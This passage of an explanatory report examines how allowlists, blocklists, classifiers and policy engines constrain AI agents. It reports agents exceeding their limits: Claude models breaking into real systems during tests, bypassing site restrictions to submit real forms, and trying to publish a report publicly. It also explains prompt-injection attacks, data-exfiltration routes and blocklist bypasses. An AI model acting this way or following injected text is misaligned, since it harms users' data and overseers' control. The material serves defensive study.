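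Companies also have to decide who may add entries. GitHub lets each repository's administrators add entries by default, though the owners of an organisation can prevent this. Entries the organisation adds apply to all its repositories, and repository administrators can't remove them. This is convenient for a shared package server, but it also means that one overly broad entry affects every repository.

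In Claude Code's cloud service, each environment has its own domain list, and administrators can't add a domain to every employee's environment at once. A company with 50 developers could end up with 50 different lists. To avoid this, an owner can create a shared environment with a standard list and ask employees to use it.

Removing access can take more care than adding it. In NemoClaw, for example, one optional rule gives unrestricted access to raw files on GitHub, and a newer rule permits only reading them. Adding the newer rule doesn't cancel the older one, so an administrator who wants to tighten access has to remove the older rule first. If they forget, nothing will stop working to reveal the mistake.

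Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Asking a person to approve each request to an unlisted site avoids some of this work, but it relies on people reading the prompts.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts that asked for permission to take an action. Most of the actions were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to consider. About 62% had also tried to avoid the prompts, either by turning permission checks off at some point or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about a command.

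In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was studying. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

People also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. It suggests that a long run of harmless requests makes people more likely to approve a dangerous one, even if nobody planned the run for that purpose.

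Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier decides whether to block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so also requiring the testers' approval would have raised the total only to 943.

These figures call for caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. The prompts were also about commands, not websites. But a prompt about an unfamiliar host may be even harder to judge, since the user can learn very little from a host name about who owns the site or what the agent is about to send there.

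These results support putting routine hosts on the allowlist in advance. People are more likely to notice a dangerous destination if they see only a few prompts, all for unusual hosts. If the product asked about every new host, users would approve almost all of them, and the allowlist would look stricter than it was.

A classifier can also use information that a list of hosts doesn't contain. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the upload, but a host allowlist might well have permitted it, because coding agents often need code-sharing sites. Anthropic has since given the classifier information about whether a code upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

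The classifier also makes mistakes. It missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different. A fixed limit on destinations is still useful underneath a classifier, because a proxy doesn't make errors of judgement about whether a host is on its list.

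### Two failures of enforcement in 2026

An allowlist or blocklist limits an agent only if the network enforces it. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline test environments to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify that the test environments are isolated before every evaluation.

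An agent may also get around a restriction without an attacker telling it to. In October, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had disclosed that Claude worked around site restrictions and submitted real forms during tests and internal use. Southern also reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

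## When an allowed site carries content written by strangers

Even an allowlist that the network enforces perfectly lets an agent read what strangers posted on the permitted sites. It may also let the agent post there. In the shopping example, Eve's review reached Alice's agent through a shop that belonged on the list. A code host, a shared document or a mailbox can carry the same kind of message.

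### Two questions about each permitted site

Anyone writing an allowlist can ask two things about each site:

- Can a stranger write what the agent reads?
- Can the agent write what a stranger reads?

A stranger who can write on an allowed site can plant hostile instructions for the agent to read. The site can also leak private data if a stranger can read what the agent writes there, whether in a public comment, a private message, a form or a file in the attacker's own account.

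An allowed site can expose an agent to strangers' text without giving it a way to send information out. For example, an agent can read readers' comments on a newspaper's site, but if it isn't logged in, it can't post there and may have no other way to send information out through the site. With a survey service, the reverse can be true, because the agent may never read a stranger's text there but can send information to a stranger by filling in their form.

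Checking the host name can't show whether an agent is opening its owner's code or a stranger's comment, or whether it is saving its work privately or publishing it, because the host name in the request is the same either way.

An attacker can plant instructions on one allowed site and have the agent send stolen data out through another. If strangers can post content on four allowed sites and data can leave through three, the attacker has 12 possible combinations. Closing two of the three routes out leaves four combinations, which may not help much, since the attacker needs only one. Closing the last route stops data theft altogether, but it doesn't stop sabotage, because an agent that can delete or change things on an allowed site can do damage without sending anything to anyone.

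### A coding agent with three permitted sites

Suppose a company lets a coding agent reach only a code host, a package registry and a documentation site. This list is far shorter than vendors' default lists, and all three sites have good reputations.

| Site | Can a stranger write what the agent reads? | Can the agent write what a stranger reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | Yes, in public code, issues and comments | Yes, in a public repository or a comment |
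| Package registry | Yes, in packages and their descriptions | Yes, by publishing a package |
| Documentation site | No, if its owner writes every page | No, if it has no comments, forms or accounts |

*What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a review by the AI security company PromptArmor, reaches similar conclusions about real services. Anyone with a free account can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so an injection could make an agent publish private data there for the attacker to collect. On GitHub, the agent could upload the data to a public repository, and the attacker could keep posting new instructions for the agent to fetch.

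The review also covers two allowlist entries that permit more than they appear to. The first is docs.google.com, which a company may list so that its agent can read the company's documents. The same host also serves Google Forms, including forms that belong to attackers. The second is a wildcard for shared cloud storage, like the ones on Claude Code's default list.

PromptArmor also tests whether a service would accept an attacker's credentials, which is easy to overlook. Even if a company gives its agent no account on a site, injected text that supplies one could still get the agent to send data there. The review explains what these services permit but doesn't measure how often attackers exploit this, so it is more useful for checking a list than for estimating risk.

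### Narrowing the code host or making access read-only

The company could let the agent reach only one private repository on the code host. Strangers can't post issues there or read what the agent saves. Some of their text may still get in, because members copy in outside code and paste customers' complaints into issues.

Since all repositories share one host name, the company needs a proxy that checks the path or the credentials in each request. Giving the agent a key that works for only one repository is simpler, but it doesn't stop the agent from using someone else's key.

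Even then, outside text can come in through the package registry, and data can go out through it. The company could replace the registry with an internal copy that contains only approved packages. This would stop data from leaving through the registry and let in much less outside text, but someone would have to approve each package.

Alternatively, the company could leave the list as it is and make access to all three sites read-only. The agent then couldn't publish, post or delete anything there, which would remove the obvious ways to send data out. But it would still read the same pages, so injected text could still lead it to install a harmful package or give its user a false answer.

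| Arrangement | Entrances left | Exits left |
|---|---|---|
| The original three sites | Code host and registry | Code host and registry |
| One private repository instead of the whole code host | Registry, and outside text that members bring in | Registry |
| All three sites read-only | Code host and registry | None, if reading a page can't send data to a stranger |
| One private repository and an internal registry | Outside text that members or approved packages bring in | None to strangers |

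The condition in the third row is harder to meet than it sounds. Restricting an agent to GET requests doesn't guarantee it because, as PromptArmor points out, an ordinary GET request can submit data to a Google form. The restriction can also block harmless work, since Git, the usual tool for managing code, generally uses POST requests even to download code over the web. A read-only rule therefore has to depend on what each request does at the service receiving it.

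### How agents respond to hostile posts

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on private copies of the code host GitLab and of a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker could create posts, issues and comments, but couldn't change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people had written. The researchers chose these limits partly because agent developers already used allowlists and blocklists, which made it less realistic to assume that the attacker controlled the whole site.

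In each test, the user asked for something simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker had one of 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the e-mail address on their account. With two user tasks for each goal and two ways of delivering the injection, there were 84 tests. A language model read the record of each test to judge whether the agent had started on the attacker's goal, and a program checked the site afterwards to see whether the agent had achieved it.

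| Model | Started on the attacker's goal | Achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

The first four models had an extra instruction not to obey text on web pages. OpenAI had trained o1 to give such text a low priority, but o1 still started on the attacker's goal in 72 of the 84 tests and achieved it in 14. Agents often failed to achieve the attacker's goal because they clicked the wrong thing or returned to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence" and warned that attacks might become more effective as agents improved.

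Attackers did better when they knew the user's task, because they could present their instructions as part of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 started on the attacker's goal in 50% of tests with these tailored injections and 32% with general ones, but it never achieved the goal in the general tests. An attacker who posts on a public issue can often guess the task, since most agents that open the issue are there to read, answer or fix it.

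A site allowlist would have prevented few of the attackers' 21 goals. Only 5 required the agent to open an address belonging to the attacker. The agent could carry out the other 16 without leaving the permitted site. One of these was to make GitLab notify the attacker's server about new comments. GitLab's own server would send those notifications, so they would bypass a proxy around the agent.

More detailed rules have a similar weakness. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a system that can let a browser agent comment on GitLab issues but not create access keys. The system doesn't check what a permitted comment contains, so the agent could still post something private or abusive.

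### Newer models and better-disguised attacks

Current models resist the WASP attacks much better. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, adapted 42 of the tests and added two harder sets. They assumed that the user had written an allowlist of trusted sites and e-mail contacts, so attackers could reach the agent only through material such as posts, e-mails and reviews. These are their results for agents without special protection:

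| Kind of attack | Tests | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from WASP | 42 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| A harmful step that the text presents as necessary for the task | 65 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| A false detail in place of the correct one | 78 | 43.6% | 38.5% |

The figures don't show which model is safer, because an attack on Qwen counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna had only one run. The difference between the rows is more informative, since the same models resisted almost all of the WASP attacks but failed about 40% of the time when the attacker's text fitted the task better.

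In the false-detail tests, the attacker might recommend a malicious copy of a programming project and add fake replies in support. The copy and the original can be on the same code host, so a host list can't allow one and block the other. The attacker might also give the wrong username for a colleague, or write from an address that closely resembles a colleague's. The agent then does the kind of thing its user asked for, but with the wrong project or person.

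Seip and colleagues also tried ten attacks they considered hard on two Claude models running with Anthropic's standard safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every ordinary task. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which e-mailed a sales report to an impostor both times. A list of permitted sites wouldn't have stopped this, because the mail service had to be on the list. A list of permitted recipients could have, if it used the full address and not the display name.

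*WASP* distinguished between starting an attacker's task and finishing it because the agents of early 2025 often failed to finish what they started. Such failures offer less protection now, since the unprotected GPT-5.6 Luna agent completed more than 97% of the user's tasks in the first two sets. An agent that capable can probably also do most of what an attacker asks, if it starts.

### Comments that look helpful

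Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, built a travel website called City-Explorer and posted hostile comments on it. They asked four browser agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) to do ordinary tasks there, such as summarising a page. They wrote most of the comments to look like advice or system notices that would help with the task.

The researchers demonstrated nine kinds of harm, including switching on the user's camera, stealing passwords, posting in the user's name and stopping the task early. They tested Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that stopped the agent from working or redirected it to another site succeeded 90–100% of the time, and those that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded 80–100%.

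These rates are high partly because the researchers sometimes reworded the more complex attacks until they worked. A real attacker could do the same, but the figures don't measure how often a first attempt succeeds. The models tested are also old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

In one test, the researchers told Operator to summarise a City-Explorer page and handle everything itself while the user was away. A hostile comment on the page led Operator to post an embarrassing comment from the user's account on the same site. An allowlist containing only City-Explorer would have permitted every request in this attack. Operator was much less likely to post without asking when the user hadn't told it to work unsupervised.

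Other attacks required the agent to leave the site. In one, Browser Use sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker's server, a transfer that a strict host list would have blocked. Shapira and colleagues consider restrictions on an agent's permissions, including lists of web addresses, relevant to six of their nine kinds of harm. The other three are stopping the task, trapping the agent in a loop and giving the user a false answer, all of which an attacker can cause without sending the agent to another site.

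### Pages that contain other sites

A permitted page may also contain frames from other sites, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Browsers keep content from different sites apart under a rule called the same-origin policy, but an agent that can read the whole page and type into it may be able to get around that policy.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They demonstrated a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, in which a malicious page used the agent to steal content from another site's frame. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions for such an attack, so one could work if a prompt injection succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't show that an injection would succeed in these browsers.

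A site allowlist would stop the demonstrated version of the attack if it kept the agent off the malicious page. But the attack can also go the other way, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page around it. The list's author has approved that page, but the hostile text comes from a company that sells advertising space on it. Chrome plans to hide frames from unrelated origins to address this.

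In a modern browser, the demonstrated version of the attack also requires the sensitive site to let other pages display it in a frame and to have fairly loose cookie settings. Many sites that handle private information probably don't meet both conditions.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful replies, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full attack that included a prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the browsers with the strongest protection gave their agents only limited information about a page. Those agents could also do less, so a user who wants an agent to fill in forms across several sites may not find the safer browsers very useful.

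### Product flaws with permitted exits

Researchers have found allowed routes for leaking data in products that companies were already using. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's e-mails and files. Without the employee clicking on anything, a stranger's e-mail could cause Copilot to send out private data through a Microsoft service that Copilot's Content Security Policy permitted. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

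Noma Security disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak in September 2025. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. A stranger could put instructions in a sales enquiry form, and an agent that later read the enquiry could send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. The domain's registration had expired, so the researchers bought it for about $5. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents.

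VentureBeat describes a more recent flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Injected text could make the agent send out private data through Anthropic's own API, which the sandbox allowed it to reach. PromptArmor found that the attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

These permitted destinations need different fixes. Nobody needed Salesforce's expired domain, so regular checks of the list could have led to its removal. An agent that runs on a company's model usually has to contact that company's API, so a safer rule would permit only the API functions the agent needs and only the user's own credentials. NVIDIA's rule for its model server is similarly narrow, permitting only two kinds of request.

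### How far better-trained models solve the problem

If models ignored every hostile instruction, it would matter much less who could post on a permitted site. Developers have made progress towards this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. In July, it reported that resistance to prompt injection was where Claude Opus 5 had improved most over Opus 4.8 in the company's agent safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every such test the company reports. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

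Success rates in these tests are often very low, but they depend heavily on the attack:

| Model | Kind of test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's adaptive attacks on coding agents | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's adaptive attacks on coding agents | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks, in the user's own message | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, in material the agent reads | 3.77% |
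| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks, in material the agent reads | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Harder tests by Seip and colleagues | 38.5% |

The first two figures come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, as reported by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks matter most for an allowlist, because a stranger's post reaches the agent as material it reads. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones.

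The two results for GPT-5.6 Luna differ by a factor of 13. The tests used different tasks and software, and Seip and colleagues tried to write attacks that fitted the user's task. Neither figure is the probability that an ordinary web page will hijack the model, but together they show that a low rate on a developer's tests can be a poor guide to how the model handles different attacks.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in its browser tests, which included reproductions of published attacks. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its instructions encouraged it to follow directions on web pages. In one set of 40 tests, however, the two models showed they could do the ordinary task in only 28. If 10% of such attacks worked, 28 tests would still produce no successes about one time in 20. The result is good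 evidence against the high success rates of 2025, but it can't rule out a rate of a few per cent.

*ANGLER* (2026), which tests web agents against an attacker that adapts, found a similar contrast between kinds of attack. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with hostile page elements such as pop-ups in at most 5.4% of tests, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. What the paper calls direct prompt injection achieved the attacker's goal in about 33% of tests on each model. A developer who tested only the page elements would have concluded that the agents were much safer.

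Models also differ in how well they resist prompt injection, so a company can't assume that progress at one laboratory protects an agent built on another's model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action 1–3% of the time, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models now have successors.

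Whether a success rate of a few per cent is acceptable depends on how often the agent encounters an attack. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or one per 78,000 addresses. If an agent opened addresses at random and 3.77% of injections succeeded, an attack would succeed about once every two million pages, a risk many users would accept.

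Attackers, however, can put their text where a particular agent will read it. A company's coding agent may read every new issue on a public project, and anyone can open an issue. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, 18 attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. But the attacker can keep changing the wording and needs only one attempt to work.

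Training a model to refuse strangers' instructions also doesn't fully protect against false details, because the hostile text may contain no instruction. If a user asks an agent to install the plug-in that a forum recommends, the agent has to take the name from the forum. An agent that ignored everything strangers wrote would be safe from a false name but couldn't do the task. The agent has to check the name against a better source, and for some details no such source exists.

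### What a site allowlist still does

A site allowlist is still worth having because it forces attackers to work through sites they don't own. Attackers can control the layout of their own pages, add pop-ups and show the agent something different from what people see, but on a permitted forum they can usually only post text. This matters most for weaker models. In *ANGLER*, GPT-4o engaged with hostile pop-ups in 83.3% of tests, and the attacker achieved the goal in 42.3%. An allowlist would prevent most such attacks, although a malicious advertisement on a permitted page might still show a hostile pop-up.

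Site owners can also help, for example by deleting a hostile forum post and closing the account behind it. Nobody is likely to do this on an attacker's own server. Agent developers can concentrate their testing on the ways strangers can still put content on allowed sites. Parker writes that Google's automated tests of Chrome's agent prioritize attacks that could reach many people, such as those delivered through social media posts and advertisements.

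A shorter allowlist makes it harder for an attacker to collect a stolen file. Without a list, the attacker can send the file to any server on the internet. With a list of three sites, the attacker needs a way to retrieve the file through one of them, and the company can check each site for this risk in advance. Checking every site becomes impractical with a default list of more than 100 entries.

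The two questions also help decide how long a list can be. An agent that reads public documentation, has no private data and can't change anything could safely have a long list with many entrances, since the worst likely result is a bad answer. An agent with access to customer records needs a list with almost no exits, even if its users must then post its replies themselves.

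## Lists of permitted commands, tools and requests

A list of permitted actions can let an agent read customer records without letting it delete them. A site allowlist can't make this distinction, because both actions happen on the same site. Depending on the agent, entries in an action list may be commands, tools with particular settings, or requests to a website. Developers can also use the list to stop an agent from sending data out through a permitted site while still letting it read there.

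### How coding agents check a command

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands. *One Goal, Many Commands* describes the usual way to check these commands. The software around the model refuses commands on a blocklist, runs those on an allowlist, and by default refers any others to the user or a classifier.

Here are two sample rules in the style of Claude Code:

```
deny:  Bash(git push *)
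allow: Bash(git log *)
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. The agent can view a project's history without asking, but Claude Code refuses commands that begin with `git push`, which upload changes. According to Anthropic, blocked entries always take priority over permitted ones, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad block. When a line joins several commands, Claude Code checks each one separately. It runs the line without asking only if every command is permitted, and refuses the line if any command is blocked.

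A rule checks only the text of a command, not its effect, so it can miss the same command written another way or a different program that does the same job. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A failed match matters less in an allowlist than in a blocklist. Suppose a user permits a download tool only for addresses on GitHub. If the agent puts an option before the address, the rule no longer matches and the user gets an unnecessary prompt. If a blocklist rule fails to match, the command it was meant to stop may run.

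### How many blocklists have gaps

*One Goal, Many Commands* tested 1,709 command blocklists from public GitHub projects that used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. A model suggested other programs that might have the same effect as a blocked command. Software then ran each suggestion in a sandbox and checked the result, for example whether a test file had disappeared.

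The study covered seven file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting. Depending on the operation, 69.0–98.6% of the lists that blocked one way of doing it left at least one other way open. The true shares may be higher, because the model may have missed some programs.

On one standard Linux installation, blocking every program that can read a file would take an average of 217 more blocklist entries. The average is 54 for deleting a file and only 3 for changing its permissions. A blocklist may therefore be practical for actions that few programs can perform. Installing more programs could increase these counts.

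Hidden abilities in programs were not the main cause of the gaps. 40.1% of programs whose short help page mentioned the operation could get past a list, compared with 5.7% of the others. Less popular programs were more likely to be missing from the lists, probably because the people writing the lists didn't know them. Programs with several functions got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs with one. List writers may leave such programs off deliberately because the agent needs them for harmless work, much as office allowlists permit Windows tools that attackers can misuse.

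The researchers had to use each list to infer what its author wanted to block. Some authors may only have wanted to stop an agent from accidentally deleting files with its usual command, and a short list can do that. A lecture at UT Austin describes blocked command patterns as protection against accidents but not against a program that tries to get around them.

### From blocked commands to permitted ones

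In 2025, the security company Backslash found at least four ways for a hijacked agent to get around the command blocklist in Cursor. Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor acknowledged the problems and would deprecate the blocklist in version 1.3. Cursor kept its allowlist, but Backslash later wrote that Cursor had removed the blocklist completely.

Google has made a similar change in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* still documents a list of permitted commands but marks the corresponding setting for blocked commands as deprecated. That setting checked only the start of each command, so it was easy to get around. Users can still block a command, but only by writing a rule for a separate policy engine.

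Claude Code had a blocklist inside an allowlist. It permitted some read-only commands by default but blocked certain patterns in their arguments, the extra text that tells a command what to do. Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* describes eight ways to get past the patterns and run other commands without approval. Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 1.0.93. Claude Code now asks for approval if it can't fully analyse a command, rather than treating it as read-only.

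Allowlists also failed in the same period. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), Claude Code's default list of safe commands was once so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. NIST's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* records that in Cursor versions before 1.3, an attacker could get unlisted commands past the allowlist. These were serious flaws, but a vendor can find an overly broad entry by reading its own allowlist, while finding what is missing from a blocklist requires thinking of every program that could do the same harm.

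OpenAI advises Codex users to permit a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of a whole programming language. Permitting a whole language lets the agent run any program it writes in that language. Users often add such broad entries to avoid approval prompts, so Claude Code ignores the ones it recognises when auto mode is on. Anthropic concedes that its list of risky entries "will inevitably be incomplete", and *One Goal, Many Commands* found a standard program missing from a similar built-in list.

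Vendors now also rely on sandboxes and classifiers. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a mode that became the recommended default in May 2026. In this mode, commands on the allowlist run immediately, others run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits, and a classifier reviews the rest. Users can tell the classifier in plain English which actions to block, so a kind of blocklist has returned, although a model now interprets it. Cursor calls its modes best-effort guardrails and doesn't present them as a hard security boundary.

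A classifier can assess a command by its effects rather than its form. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier for auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A command allowlist has the same weakness, because permission to delete files in general doesn't show that the user wants a particular file deleted.

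### Rules for tools and their arguments

Many agents act through tools built for a single purpose, such as sending an e-mail. Each call gives the tool's name and a few labelled arguments, such as the recipient and the text. Rules for these calls are easier to write than rules for commands because there are far fewer ways to express the same action.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of such rules. A rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. It also specifies what happens after a refusal, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user or send the agent an error message. This rule, in simplified form, lets an agent send Slack messages only to Alice:

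```
allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
```

Progent checks rules that forbid tool calls before rules that allow them, and refuses any call that matches neither. Organisations, developers and users can write permanent rules that apply to every task. For each new task, a model writes further rules based on the user's request and the list of available tools. It does this before the agent reads any outside material, so an attacker can't influence the first version of these rules.

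That version may be too narrow. In an example from the paper, Alice asks her agent to do whatever an e-mail titled "TODOs for the week" says. At first, the rules only let the agent search for that e-mail. The e-mail asks for a summary of her recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes permitting three more tools. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model proposes restricting the messages to her.

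Progent automatically applies any update that narrows its rules, meaning that the new rules permit nothing the old ones refused. If *A(P)* is the set of all calls that the current rules *P* permit, an update to new rules *P′* is a narrowing when *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*. A program called a solver checks this for all possible arguments, without using a language model. Any other update needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one.

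Later, one of Alice's messages turns out to contain an instruction to forward her inbox to Eve. No rule permits sending e-mail, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary. If the instruction also misleads the model that writes the rules, that model may propose a rule permitting e-mail. The solver then detects that the new rule would expand the agent's permissions, and someone has to approve it before it takes effect.

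### How much Progent reduces attacks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten kinds of agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also wrote the rules.

| Test | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
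| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The Progent paper reports that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. With some other models, task success fell slightly when there was no attack. Under attack, agents completed more of their users' tasks with Progent.

These tests automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates show that the model usually wrote sensible rules, without relying on anyone to refuse a bad update. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. The reviewer was also security-conscious, unlike the many Claude Code testers who approved dangerous commands.

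Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A model reading only the task and the descriptions had little basis for telling them apart. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules by hand, the rules stopped every attack.

The Progent researchers left out of their tests two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop these because booking a hotel is part of the task. Attacks with false details, such as a wrong username, may succeed for the same reason, unless a rule already contains the right value. Progent also doesn't check what the agent tells its user.

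*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises the approach because its guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete. It also warns that hostile text could cause an update that relaxes the rules. Progent checks expansions, so such an update would take effect only if it were approved by mistake or automatically. But a busy user may well approve a change that sounds related to the task.

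### Other sources of rules

Developers of newer systems disagree about how much information a model should see when it writes the rules. In *ClawGuard* (2026), the model writes rules for sites, files and tools, and is supposed to leave doubtful actions for the user to approve. It writes the rules from the user's request alone, so a hostile web page can't affect them, but Alice's request to follow a to-do list would give it almost no information to base them on.

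*NOMOS* (2026) describes rules that come from an organisation's written policy instead of the user's task. Software checks the rules for defects in advance, and enforcing them requires no model calls, whereas Progent needs a model for each task. Such rules could enforce a company's limit on refunds, for example. But they would have to permit everything any legitimate task might need, so they may be too broad for a particular task.

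A rule can also depend on where an argument's value came from. *ActGov* (2026) separates permission to do a task from permission to use a particular value in it. An agent might be allowed to send an invoice, but not to an address taken from a stranger's e-mail. The system can still accept a value the user never mentioned if the agent obtained it legitimately from an earlier tool. *LivePI* (2026) describes rules that also depend on earlier events in the session, such as whether the agent has been exposed to untrusted material.

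These systems check a call after the agent proposes it. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes applying a task's restrictions earlier, while the model is producing its output, so that a forbidden call should never appear. Both approaches need a correct set of restrictions.

### Why clicks are hard to control

A browser agent may have only a few basic tools, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. In a webmail program, one click may open a message and another may delete it. A Progent rule could permit or forbid clicking, or limit it to part of the screen, but the same position can hold a different button after the page scrolls or the window changes size. Shi and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover agents that work this way.

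*ceLLMate* calls this mismatch between an action and its meaning a semantic gap. In an early experiment, its researchers blocked an agent from going directly to a particular site, but the agent reached it through a search engine. It isn't practical to list and block every way of reaching a page because there are so many.

Their solution is to check the request that results from a click. When an agent deletes a message or places an order, the browser has to send a request to the site's server, usually with a recognisable address and type. The request looks much the same whether the agent used a button, a menu or a keyboard shortcut. A rule for requests therefore still works when the page's appearance changes, and it can be much more specific than Chrome's division of sites into read-only and read-writable.

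### From a request to a permitted action

The ceLLMate system first needs a map from each site's requests to their meanings, which the paper calls an agent sitemap. The researchers expect the site's own developers to supply it. This is part of their example for Amazon:

| Request | Name of the action |
|---|---|
| GET, to the shopping cart page | ViewCart |
| POST, to the shopping cart address | UpdateCart |
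| POST, to the order address at checkout | PlaceOrder |

The site's developers or another trusted group then write policies that each allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition. When a user gives the agent a task, a language model predicts which sites the task needs. For each site, it chooses the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish and fills in any values they need. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence its choice. The user sees the chosen policies and can change them before they take effect.

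A browser extension enforces the result by intercepting every request from the agent's browser session and looking up the decision. The permissions stay fixed unless the user changes them, whereas Progent can update its permissions during a task.

Suppose Alice asks the agent to view her Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. The model selects a policy for viewing the cart and one for buying with a limit, and sets the limit to 50. In simplified form, the second policy is:

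```
allow PlaceOrder if totalAmount <= 50
```

When the agent clicks the order button, the extension recognises the request as PlaceOrder. It needs the total, which appears on the checkout page but not in the request. The browser may have closed that page by then, so the extension has to save the total beforehand. It allows an order of $46 and blocks one of $54. It also allows an order of exactly $50, although Alice said "under $50". The difference is trivial, but it shows that a ready-made policy may not quite match the user's words.

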